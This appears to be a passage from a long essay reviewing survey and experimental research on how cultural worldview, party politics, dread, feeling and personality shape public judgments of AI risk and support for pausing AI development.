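The 2012 climate study found a wider cultural divide over climate risk among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. It was testing whether cultural cognition is a shortcut for people who can't follow the science, in which case it should fade as they learn more. In the study, 1,540 US adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and answered questions on basic science and numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities). Hierarchical individualists gave an average rating of 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. People with higher science and numeracy scores were slightly less worried on average, but the pattern differed by group. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

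The gap between the two groups widens only slightly as science and numeracy scores rise. The study's regression implies a gap of about 4.7 points between typical members when both score one standard deviation below average, and about 5.6 points when both score one above. Most of the disagreement is therefore also present among people with low scores. On nuclear power, the same regression implies that better-informed people were less worried in both groups, especially among hierarchical individualists.

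The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) reports the same pattern for fracking and concealed handguns, and concludes that people use all their reasoning ability to defend their group's beliefs. The climate survey alone can't support that conclusion. The researchers called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments.

### Objections

A later replication only partly supported the experiment that was meant to fill this gap. Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of numbers that was easy to misread. Numerate people did better than others when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. This pattern became known as motivated numeracy. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tried to replicate it on five contentious issues with a large representative US sample.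 People again did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whichever side it favored. There is still evidence that politics biases how people read data, but the claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased looks doubtful.

A separate complaint is that worldviews don't explain very much. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in the 1990s that cultural theory's scales account for only a small part of the variance in perceived risk, often under a tenth. Kahan's own results vary a lot by hazard:

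| Outcome | Already in the model | Variance explained without worldview | With worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental concern, 2004 | Demographics, politics, thrill-seeking | 21% | 27% |
| Climate change risk, 2010 | Science literacy and numeracy | 1% | 30% |
| Nuclear power risk, 2010 | Science literacy and numeracy | 9% | 15% |

Worldview adds six percentage points in two cases, which is the sort of figure Sjöberg had in mind, and 29 in the third, climate. The climate model didn't include party or ideology, so some of the 29 points probably reflect ordinary politics. Climate was also a bitterly partisan issue in the US by 2010. For a hazard that isn't yet partisan, six points is a more sensible guess than 29.

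The evidence is mixed on how much cultural worldview differs from party politics. In the climate study, the average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic. Yet they disagreed about climate more than party and ideology would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats, which is good evidence that worldview is more than party politics. The nanotechnology results support Kahan's case less well. Information moved individualists and communitarians apart by 0.27 points, hierarchs and egalitarians by 0.17, and liberals and conservatives by 0.21, so a single question about ideology would have revealed about as large a divide.

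The scales also work less well in some countries. The reliability of the individualism scale falls below 0.6 in Japan, South Korea and Mexico, compared with about 0.8 in Britain and the US. Kahan expected something like this and thinks researchers should write new questions for each country, since a Swede has no reason to react to a line about "welfare cheats" as an American would. This is reasonable, as long as researchers choose the questions before seeing which ones predict fear of technology.

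Stephen Rayner, another cultural theorist, thought that worldviews belong to institutions rather than individuals, and that people take on a new outlook when they move between institutions. If that is right, worldview isn't a stable trait, and a researcher who leaves a university for an AI lab might soon see risk as people at the lab do. Kahan finds Rayner's view implausible but says that nobody has run the proper test, which would assign people to institutions at random.

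I find the most serious rival to be one that accepts the polarization and denies the bias.

Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions because they trust different sources. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate opinion in 2019. Suppose two people think there is a 50 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and both read a reassuring article by its makers and a warning from campaigners. The first thinks the makers would praise the technology whether or not it was safe, so she gives their article no weight. She thinks campaigners are three times as likely to issue a warning if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, so her estimate should rise to 75 percent. The second thinks the campaigners would issue a warning either way, but that the makers are three times as likely to offer reassurance if the technology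 is safe as if it is dangerous, so his estimate should fall to 25 percent.

Most of Kahan's experiments also fit this reading. If you're already confident that buried nuclear waste leaks, a scientist who calls it safe gives you some reason to doubt the scientist. Worldview predicts belief under both accounts, since it could be why one person trusts companies and another trusts campaigners. The accounts differ on what would change people's minds. A source with a good track record should persuade someone who is reasoning from trust, but have much less effect on someone who is protecting their place in a group.

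Professional training may also affect how much cultural values shape people's judgments. In an experiment on interpreting statutes, the public's answers followed their cultural values, but those of judges and lawyers didn't. The same judges divided along cultural lines over the dangers of legalizing marijuana. It isn't obvious which of these tasks is more like an AI researcher estimating the chance of catastrophe.

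### Worldview and belief as rival predictors

*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* presents the thesis that values are "cognitively prior to facts" in public conflicts over risk. If so, worldview and belief are only partly competing explanations of support for a pause. As with worry in the invented survey, worldview could predict support less well than belief does and still be the source of much of the disagreement, because it would affect support by shaping belief.

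The studies of the white male effect, nanotechnology and climate show that worldview correlates with judgments of risk, but none of them measured how people choose between plans. Worldview could easily affect that choice directly, as well as through perceived risk. An individualist might believe there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and still oppose a ban because they don't want any government to have that much power.

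There is a further complication, which is that a preference already appears near the start of Kahan's account. Individualists resist claims of danger because accepting them would justify restrictions that they dislike. In one of the group's experiments, people read a newspaper story about a scientific panel's findings on global warming. Individualists and hierarchists were more likely to believe that warming was real, human-caused and dangerous when the panel recommended nuclear power than when it recommended stricter pollution controls. Campbell and Kay found much the same with Republicans and free-market remedies. (A defender of the trust-based reading could reply that the recommendation told readers something about the panel's politics.)

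If this holds for AI, a person's p(doom) partly reflects what they think of a pause. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same evidence of danger, then having some people read about a ban with prison terms and others about a crash program to build defensive AI. If individualists who read about the ban gave a lower p(doom) than individualists who read about the crash program, the most likely reason would be that they disliked the ban.

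## Cultural worldviews and opinions about AI

In April and May 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured people's values and asked the same people whether AI would benefit them and whether it should be used and regulated. This let them test whether worldview also predicts what people want done about AI. None of their questions mentioned a pause, though, and they ran the survey about a year and a half before ChatGPT's public release.

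### The 2021 surveys

The larger survey sampled 3,524 US adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race and region. The other covered 425 students finishing a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's program. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the students experts. Most worked in computing, but only 12 percent worked directly in AI.

Respondents answered four statements for each of four values. The statements on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. Those on risk aversion covered everyday personal risks, with no mention of technology. Techno-skepticism meant general unease about new technology and distrust of the motives behind it. Its statements covered discomfort with new technologies, the belief that they serve profit more than people, worry about where technology is heading, and the view that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". All these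 questions came before any mention of AI.

Respondents then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. They rated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. Someone who wants companies to police themselves could favor careful management but oppose government regulation. The survey repeated the questions for six applications, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

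Enthusiasm for using AI was a poor predictor of opposition to regulating it. The students were much more enthusiastic than the public about using AI, by 1.17 points, and somewhat more supportive of careful management, by 0.28, but the two groups supported government regulation equally. Within the public, older and more conservative people were less enthusiastic about using AI and also less supportive of regulating it.

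### Values and perceived benefit as predictors

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fitted a structural equation model to the public's answers (they had too few students to do the same for them). In the model, values and demographics affect perceived benefit, and perceived benefit affects support. Values and demographics can also affect support directly. The researchers then fitted the model twice more, once with every path from values set to zero and once with every path from perceived benefit to support set to zero. The shares of variance explained were:

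| Outcome | Full model | Without paths from values | Without paths from perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to benefit oneself | 27% | 13% | 55% |
| Expecting AI to benefit society | 26% | 11% | 54% |
| Support for using AI | 47% | 46% | 77% |
| Support for careful management | 24% | 9% | 22% |
| Support for government regulation | 20% | 8% | 19% |

For regulation, removing the values lowers predictive performance by 12 percentage points, while removing perceived benefit lowers it by only one. This looks like good evidence for the strong claim, since a set of traits predicts a policy preference much better than a belief does. By contrast, values seem to hardly matter for using AI.

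The conclusion about using AI is wrong because it leaves out the indirect effect, as do the 3 points that worry added in the invented survey. Without the paths from values, the model explains only about half as much of the variation in perceived benefit. In the full model, about half of the total effect of values and demographics on support for use occurs indirectly, through perceived benefit.

The 77 percent is also odd, because removing a predictor from an ordinary regression can't increase the share of variance explained. It could here because the researchers re-estimated the rest of the model each time. Perceived benefit and support for use are very closely correlated, and without a path between them, the estimated influence of values probably had to be inflated to reproduce that correlation. If so, the 19 percent for regulation doesn't cleanly measure what values explain without perceived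 benefit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found signs that the full model fits support for use poorly, and they advise caution about the 47 percent.

Those problems have less effect on the drop from 20 to 8 percent for regulation. Values did predict support for regulation, but the comparison with beliefs is weak, mainly because expecting to benefit from AI is very different from expecting a catastrophe. A person could think that AI will make most people richer and also has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The survey didn't ask when powerful AI would arrive or how likely a disaster was. It found that values predicted support better than expecting to benefit did, but there was little reason to think that belief would decide people's views on regulation.

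The study also measured values more reliably than beliefs about benefit. Each value had four questions, and the model corrected for noise in the answers, while each belief had only one question. This tends to make the beliefs look less important than they are, as in the invented survey with an unreliable p(doom).

Techno-skepticism also overlaps with beliefs about danger, since someone who fears an AI disaster would probably agree that technology has become unmanageable. Some of the 12 points could therefore reflect beliefs about danger rather than values. The comparison removes all four values at once, so it can't show how much each one contributes.

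### Egalitarians who liked AI

Cultural theory predicts that individualists will welcome a new commercial technology and egalitarians will distrust it. Individualists did tend to support using AI. But egalitarians expected to benefit more from it than other people did, and they also tended to support using it. So did risk-averse people. With many earlier technologies, egalitarianism and risk aversion had gone with less support. Egalitarian members of the public were even keener on AI weapons, although egalitarian students were less keen. (The survey's description of these weapons mentioned that they could put fewer service members in danger.)

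O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have thought automated systems could weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, an egalitarian might prefer a computer to a prejudiced loan officer. The theory can explain this, but it could have explained the opposite result just as easily, on the grounds that egalitarians associate AI with powerful companies. The theory can't predict opinions about AI unless researchers measure what AI means to each group before looking at how much each group supports it.

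The result could also come from estimating the effects of all four values together, which can reverse the sign of one of them. Suppose support for AI correlates −0.4 with techno-skepticism and −0.1 with risk aversion, and the two traits correlate 0.5 with each other. Cautious people then support AI slightly less than other people do. But risk aversion gets a regression coefficient of about +0.13, because among people who are equally skeptical of technology, the cautious ones support AI slightly more. Techno-skepticism and risk aversion were positively correlated in the public sample, so this may be what happened.

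Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost anything. Kahan's short scales balance statements that lean in opposite directions, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues dropped the reversed statements because they worked badly in pilot tests. A respondent who clicked "agree" on everything would therefore have seemed egalitarian, individualist, risk-averse and supportive of AI. There is some sign that this happened. People who score high on individualism usually score low on egalitarianism, and this pattern was much clearer among the students than among the public. The difference shrank when the researchers excluded inattentive respondents. However, their main results barely changed, so careless agreement probably isn't the whole explanation.

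The reversed signs are a reason not to assume that egalitarians will react to AI as they did to nuclear power. But they aren't strong evidence that egalitarians like AI, and the public has learned a lot about AI companies since 2021.

### Optimism about science

More recent international data also suggest that general attitudes toward technology predict opinions about AI better than wider social values do. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, 57 percent said good. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better, which is nearly the reverse of techno-skepticism.

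Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49 percent among religious social traditionalists to 62 percent among secular individualists. These groups accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in people's answers.

That figure understates how well values predict opinions about AI, because sorting people into eleven groups discards most of what the survey recorded about them. Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model on 287 pieces of information about each person and found that many small differences together were fairly informative. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 percent of the time, or 75 percent without the question about science.

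The importance of optimism about science also varied by place. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the group of countries most favorable to AI, people were the least optimistic about science, and optimists were no more likely than other people to favor AI. Among secular, cosmopolitan liberals, those who wanted more redistribution were less likely to think AI was good. This suggests that egalitarians in that group may be less favorable to AI, the opposite of the American result from 2021. However, wanting redistribution is only part of what Kahan's scale measures, and Flanders and Nungsari describe their analysis as exploratory.

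### Fear and the strictness of rules in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* comes closer to measuring policy preferences than a question about whether AI is good for humanity does. It uses telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023 and a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend directly on one another. The researchers allowed politics to influence opinions about AI but ruled out the reverse, so the map can't test which came first.

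In the study's network, voting intention is directly linked to support for legal rules on AI. Among people who intended to vote for the left, 94 percent supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 88 percent of those who intended to vote for the right. Voting intention explains none of the variation in people's views on whether existing policy, here the EU's proposed AI rules, is adequate. The study's discussion nevertheless describes support for legal rules as largely mediated by those views, which makes it sound as if ideology works through them.

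Fear that AI would become uncontrollable was the main influence on views of the EU's rules. Of the people who felt this fear strongly, 48 percent thought the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly rejected it. Yet fear made little difference to whether people wanted legal requirements at all. Legal requirements were supported by 93 percent of people who found the EU's rules too weak and 92 percent of those who found them appropriate, but only 73 percent of those who found them too strict.

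Since 90 percent of Germans wanted some legal requirements for AI, asking whether AI needs rules could not show most of the influence of fear. That influence appears when people are asked how strict the rules should be. A survey about pausing AI would also ask about strictness, so studies of general support for regulation may underestimate how much beliefs about danger affect which AI strategy people prefer.

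The study's headline percentages are also easy to misread, because they appear to be shares of the small part of the variance that its network can predict. The study attributes 33 percent of the variance in support for legal requirements to views of the EU's rules, and 13 percent to voting intention. But by its own table of probabilities, views of the rules account for only between 4 and 5 percent of the variance in individual answers.

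### Military AI

People who consider AI dangerous don't always want less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US, China and Germany. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The researchers compared general opinions about AI with hawkishness, a lasting readiness to see military force as necessary and legitimate.

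Perceived benefit from AI and hawkishness both predicted support for military AI. On seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Perceived benefit was the stronger predictor, but the measure was very broad. It covered whether AI would help the economy, governments, political parties and humanity's efforts against existential threats, so people who scored high on it may simply have liked AI.

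Jungherr and colleagues found that support for the military use of AI was 0.10 points higher for each extra point of perceived AI risk, even though one of the four risk questions was about whether unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. They had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use. Respondents may have worried that a rival would build military AI if their own country didn't, or they may have thought of AI as powerful and therefore both useful and dangerous. A habit of agreeing with statements could also have contributed, as it could have in 2021.

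The rivalry explanation resembles the reasoning that Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff. If it is correct, a high p(doom) could lead some people to want a halt and others to want their own country to hurry. Researchers who assumed that p(doom) always pushes people toward a pause would average the two responses in their regression and find that the belief had little effect.

Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with overall support for the six uses, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (standardized coefficient −0.17). So a value that seems irrelevant to views on AI in general can still matter for a question that directly involves it. Individualism could similarly matter for views on an enforced pause.

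### Party and ideology

Most polls don't measure cultural worldview, but they nearly always ask about party or ideology. In the US in 2023, these were weak predictors of who wanted to slow AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found no relationship between ideology and support for slowing development, with a standardized coefficient of 0.02. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of banning some advanced systems (0.11), but controlling for trust and perceived risk reduced this coefficient to 0.04, which wasn't statistically significant.

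Perceived risk was a far better predictor, with coefficients of 0.49 for slowing development and 0.59 for bans. It was measured with four questions, including one about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. Ideology, other demographics and exposure to AI together explained 6 to 8 percent of the variance in support, and adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46 percent. This is the best evidence among these studies against the strong claim, because slowing development and bans resemble a pause and the measure of perceived risk is at least partly about catastrophe.

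The survey measured ideology with a single question about being liberal or conservative and had no scales for individualism, egalitarianism or techno-skepticism, so a better measure of worldview might have predicted the preference better. Because the survey was conducted only once, the preference could also have come before the ideology.

Other studies also found that politics mattered little. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), identifying as a Republican or a Democrat was unrelated to concern about AI, support for developing it, or views on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Women, however, were more concerned and less supportive than men. In the seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, left-right ideology did not affect preferences about regulation.

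American opinion has since begun to divide by party. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In a Fox News poll that December, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development, and Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to want a slower pace (Balara, 2025).

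Opinions of AI companies have also diverged by party. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports that in 2024 about six in ten people in each party doubted that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, this share had risen to 65 percent among Democrats and fallen to 53 percent among Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, where the parties' views of AI companies were roughly the same in 2024 and far apart by 2026.

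People's values are unlikely to have changed much in two years. A better explanation is that AI's political associations changed. President Trump took office in 2025, promoted AI and opposed slowing it down, which gave Republicans a reason to like it and Democrats a reason not to. Evidence from other countries also suggests that it matters who is in power. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments and finds that conservative and liberal parties mostly describe AI as an opportunity, while the radical left mostly wants regulation and restriction. Governing parties are also more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology. If American voters likewise favor AI more when their own party governs, some of the new gap could close or reverse under a Democratic president.

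This would also help explain the egalitarians' views. In 2021, AI may have seemed to them like a tool for making fairer decisions. Five years later, they could easily associate it with a few very rich companies and a government they dislike. Party polls can't show whether their opinion has reversed, because those polls don't measure egalitarianism, but repeating the 2021 questions would be a cheap way to find out.

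So far, Republicans and Democrats are more divided over how to control AI than over whether to control it. In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes concern about its speed as bipartisan. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats supported reviewing the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* But in a May 2026 poll reported by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats said the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently. A verified slowdown between the US and China would require that kind of coordination. Party may therefore be a poor guide to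 whether someone wants AI to slow down, but a better guide to whether they would accept a treaty to slow it.

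## Dread, unfamiliarity and feeling in judgments of AI risk

Worldview and party describe the person judging AI. Psychologists have also studied which features make almost everyone fear some hazards more than others that kill just as many people.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine qualities. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, these included how voluntary, controllable and new the risk is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. This method became known as the psychometric paradigm. Many of the ratings rise and fall together, so most of the nine qualities reduce to two broader qualities. "Dread" covers hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and hard to think about calmly. Unfamiliarity, which researchers usually call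 "unknown risk", covers hazards that seem new and poorly understood.

Expected deaths poorly predicted what people feared. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, yet both estimated that it would kill the fewest people in an average year. Slovic later reported that people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more, and that dread was the best predictor of what they wanted done.

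These people were considering consequences, though. Many of them thought nuclear power could kill more than 10,000 people in an especially bad year. A question about an average year doesn't capture that belief. Someone who wants to pause AI might similarly expect next year to be fine but think a disastrous year is possible.

### Where AI falls

Recent work supports dread more clearly than unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine qualities. They again found a dread dimension, which was closely related to how risky people found each item. But newness and being unknown were associated with dread at least as strongly as with a separate dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found both the dread and unfamiliarity dimensions,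 but for half of the hazards it studied, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate dimension.

AI's place on this map depends on what people picture, which can be anything from a chatbot to a machine that takes over the world. A superintelligence that escapes human control would score high on nearly every quality, since it would be new, poorly understood even by scientists, involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly to huge numbers of people at once. That would place it near nuclear reactor accidents, which Slovic's respondents rated high on both dimensions. A chatbot that gets a recipe wrong would score low on dread, however new it is.

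People distinguish between uses of AI roughly by whether they are involuntary and hard to control, two qualities linked to dread. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and how positive or negative they would be overall. On a scale from −100 to 100, the scenarios rated riskiest were criminals misusing AI (68), AI supervising people's private lives (67) and AI determining warfare (66). AI being humorous was rated least risky (−23). The survey didn't ask about dread, but people don't choose to be exposed to the three riskiest scenarios, and an ordinary person can do little to control them.

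### The hazard or the person

The psychometric paradigm explains why people fear one hazard more than another, while temperament and worldview are supposed to explain why some people fear the same hazard more than others do. The two explanations are compatible, and the success of one is not evidence for or against the other. In Hussain and colleagues' data, the nine qualities predict 82 percent of the variance in perceived risk among the 1,004 average ratings, but averaging removes the differences between the people who gave the ratings.

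*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts US adults into types by their opinions of AI, notes that people who fear one technology tend to fear others. It cites the psychometric paradigm's explanation that the technologies share qualities such as novelty. Shared qualities can explain why two technologies get similar average ratings, but they can't by themselves explain why some people rate both as riskier than their neighbors do.

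To find out which source of variation is larger, researchers can have many people rate many hazards and then divide up the variance. Suppose Ada and Ben each rate a chatbot and an autonomous weapon from 1 to 7. If both give the chatbot 2 and the weapon 6, all the variation comes from the hazards. If Ada gives both a 6 and Ben gives both a 2, it all comes from the people. If Ada gives the chatbot 6 and the weapon 2 while Ben does the opposite, it comes from differences in which hazards each person rates higher. Proneness to worry should mostly raise a person's ratings of all hazards. Cultural theory, according to which egalitarians fear industry and hierarchists fear disorder, predicts more variation of the third kind.

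The German survey has nearly the right design, and its published figures allow a rough estimate. Individual risk ratings had a standard deviation of 56 points. If people didn't differ in how risky they generally found AI, their averages over 15 ratings would have a standard deviation of only about 15 points, because averaging would cancel out most of the variation. Test statistics that the same team published later imply a figure of about 31. Roughly a quarter of the variance in ratings therefore comes from differences between people that last at least as long as the survey. Differences between scenarios probably account for a tenth or slightly more. Most of the rest is a mix of individual reactions to particular scenarios and noise.

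When all the hazards involve AI, risk ratings seem to depend more on who is judging than on which hazard they are judging. This would probably reverse if the hazards ranged from bicycles to nuclear war. A habit of choosing answers toward one end of the scale could also inflate the differences between people. But that habit would make ratings of risk and value rise together, and people who saw more risk saw much less value.

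Some Germans are consistently more afraid of AI than others, but the traits measured in the survey explain little of this difference. Perceived risk correlated at −0.15 with readiness to use new technology and at −0.18 with feeling knowledgeable and capable with AI. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance. Openness and general willingness to take risks had no significant relationship with perceived risk.

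### One feeling, two judgments

A general feeling about AI plausibly shapes how risky people judge it to be. People who rate a technology as risky usually also rate it as less useful. Yet among technologies in use, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since people tend to abandon whatever is both dangerous and useless. Slovic and colleagues proposed that people derive both judgments from a quick good or bad feeling about the technology. They called this the affect heuristic.

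In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested whether people's feelings about a technology shape their judgments of both its risks and its benefits. Participants read a description of a technology, such as nuclear power, that presented either its benefits or its risks as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, even though the text gave no information about risk. In a companion experiment, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger negative link between risk and benefit, as we'd expect if the feeling comes first and reflection weakens its influence.

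Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the reading experiment about two decades later with larger samples and again found the overall pattern, except that telling people the benefits were low didn't make them see more risk. Some of the effect may have a less emotional explanation, since a reader might reasonably assume that a country wouldn't depend on a very useful power plant without first making it safe. That explanation accounts less well for the effect of time pressure.

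For AI, the affect heuristic threatens the distinction between traits and stated beliefs. Imagine two people who read the same evidence. One has a bad feeling about AI, says there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and expects few benefits. The other has a good feeling, says 3 percent and expects cures for most diseases. Belief would probably predict support for a pause better than temperament does, as in the invented survey. Yet both numbers could be little more than reports of a feeling, and an anxious temperament could be the source of the bad one. (It needn't be, as a layoff can also turn someone against AI.)

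The German results fit this account without proving it. People's average ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64. Across the 71 scenarios, average risk and benefit together explained 96 percent of the variance in average value. This could happen because people carefully weighed pros and cons, or because their ratings of risk, benefit and value all reflected the same feeling. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, quotes Philipp Brauner's suggestion that highlighting benefits may win more acceptance than reducing risks, because benefit was the stronger predictor. The survey can't support this advice because it didn't change people's beliefs about benefits or risks.

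People who thought the scenarios were more likely to happen were no more positive or negative about AI overall. This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because the list mixed good scenarios with bad ones. A person with a bad feeling about AI might think it likely to escape human control and unlikely to improve anyone's health, and the two ratings would cancel out in that person's average. A better test would be whether people who dislike AI rate the bad scenarios as more likely and the good ones as less likely. The survey's data are public, so somebody could check.

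### Experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the same scenarios to 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. The journal *AI & Society* published this comparison as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), the team also recruited 52 people from Germany and 60 from China, mainly through personal networks. The average ratings, again from −100 to 100, were:

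| Rating | German public | AI researchers | Small German sample | Small Chinese sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13 | 25 | 22 | 12 |
| Risk | 35 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| Benefit | −5 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Value | −20 | −4 | −12 | 20 |

The researchers saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and risk counted for less in their overall judgments. A one-point increase in perceived risk went with a drop in value of 0.20 points among researchers and 0.36 among the public. A one-point increase in perceived benefit went with a similar rise in value in both groups (0.62 and 0.70). The link between perceived risk and benefit was half as strong among researchers (−0.30) as among the public.

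The weaker link could mean that expertise helps people judge risk and benefit separately, but it could also reflect who becomes a researcher. People who dislike AI rarely make a career of it, and if most researchers start with similarly positive feelings, there is less variation in feeling to produce a correlation. The small German sample also casts doubt on whether expertise explains the gap over risk. Its members were mostly young and well educated, did not need any special knowledge of AI to take part, and rated the risk almost exactly as the researchers did.

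The largest disagreement was over extinction. The researchers rated the likelihood of "AI destroys humanity" at −76, close to the bottom of the scale, while the public rated it at −20. The researchers also rated the outcome itself far worse (−81 in value, against −43). The study's discussion describes the public as more negative about such threats, but its table shows the reverse.

The public also rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than AI supervising their private lives (42 against 67). Presumably they factored in how unlikely they thought it was, or didn't take the question seriously. Either way, a person's average risk rating in this survey is a poor substitute for p(doom). The ratings also don't measure strategy preferences. The closest measure is a separate question in the public survey about the most important aim for governing AI. According to Dolan, 45 percent answered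 human control and oversight, but supporters of a pause and supporters of a lab-led plan could both give that answer.

### Germany and China

Participants from China saw less risk and more benefit in AI than those from Germany, and were far more positive about it overall. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought the scenarios were. In Germany, a scenario's perceived benefit had about twice as much influence on how participants valued it as its perceived risk did (0.72 against −0.34). In China, the two had nearly equal influence (0.48 against −0.46).

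These results are weak evidence about national culture. Perceived risk differs by 15 points between the countries and by 16 between the two German samples, so the choice of German sample makes as much difference as the choice of country. Only about a dozen people from each country rated each scenario, so chance could strongly affect the ratings. It may explain why the German participants rated AI increasing social justice as the riskiest scenario of all.

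Traits don't explain the gap between the countries either. The groups had similar scores on interpersonal trust and willingness to take risks. The Germans were more ready to use new technology. In the large German survey, that readiness was associated with seeing less risk and more benefit, so the Germans should have been the more favorable group. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may partly explain the gap, but they didn't measure it.

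### What a feeling can get right

There is a good argument that feeling can inform judgments of risk as well as distort them. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year has the same expected deaths as one with a 1 in 8 million chance each year of killing all eight billion. Many people would dread the second far more, and could defend this on the grounds that nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake, and hardly any of the victims would have agreed to the gamble. The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions help people notice moral features of a risk, such as unfairness and lack of consent, that a count of deaths leaves out. On this view, the League of Women Voters was answering a broader question than how many people would die, rather than getting the arithmetic wrong.

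I think this is right about preferences but only partly right about probabilities. Irreversibility and lack of consent are reasons to want a pause at a lower probability of disaster than one would otherwise require, but they aren't reasons to think disaster more likely. Someone who says 30 percent because extinction would be so terrible has put a value judgment into a forecast. Some other qualities that go with dread and unfamiliarity are relevant to the forecast. If even a system's developers don't understand how it works and can't reliably control it, an accident is more likely, and a person might sense this risk as unease before being able to explain it.

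An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would describe an AI disaster to participants, varying whether people could recover from it and whether those at risk had agreed to it, and give everyone the same evidence about its likelihood. If the feeling tracks real features of the disaster without distorting the forecast, support for a pause should rise when the disaster is irreversible or imposed, but participants' probability estimates should not change. If those estimates also rise, the feeling has distorted the forecast.

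## Optimism, worry and other personality traits

If a bad feeling about AI often comes from an anxious or gloomy temperament, ordinary personality tests should predict what people think of AI, and they do, but only weakly. Nobody seems to have checked whether optimism, a general expectation that things will turn out well, predicts support for a pause.

### Dispositional optimism

Psychologists call that general expectation dispositional optimism. They usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985 and later revised with Michael Bridges. The revised test has six statements that count toward the score. Three are hopeful, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and three are gloomy, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will". People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researcher reverses the scores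 for the gloomy statements and adds up all six. *Neurostructural correlates of optimism*, which used the test on Chinese adolescents, reports a reliability of 0.74.

Low optimism and neuroticism are hard to tell apart in practice. *Observed Workplace Incivility toward Women* measured negativity by reverse-scoring the original optimism test.

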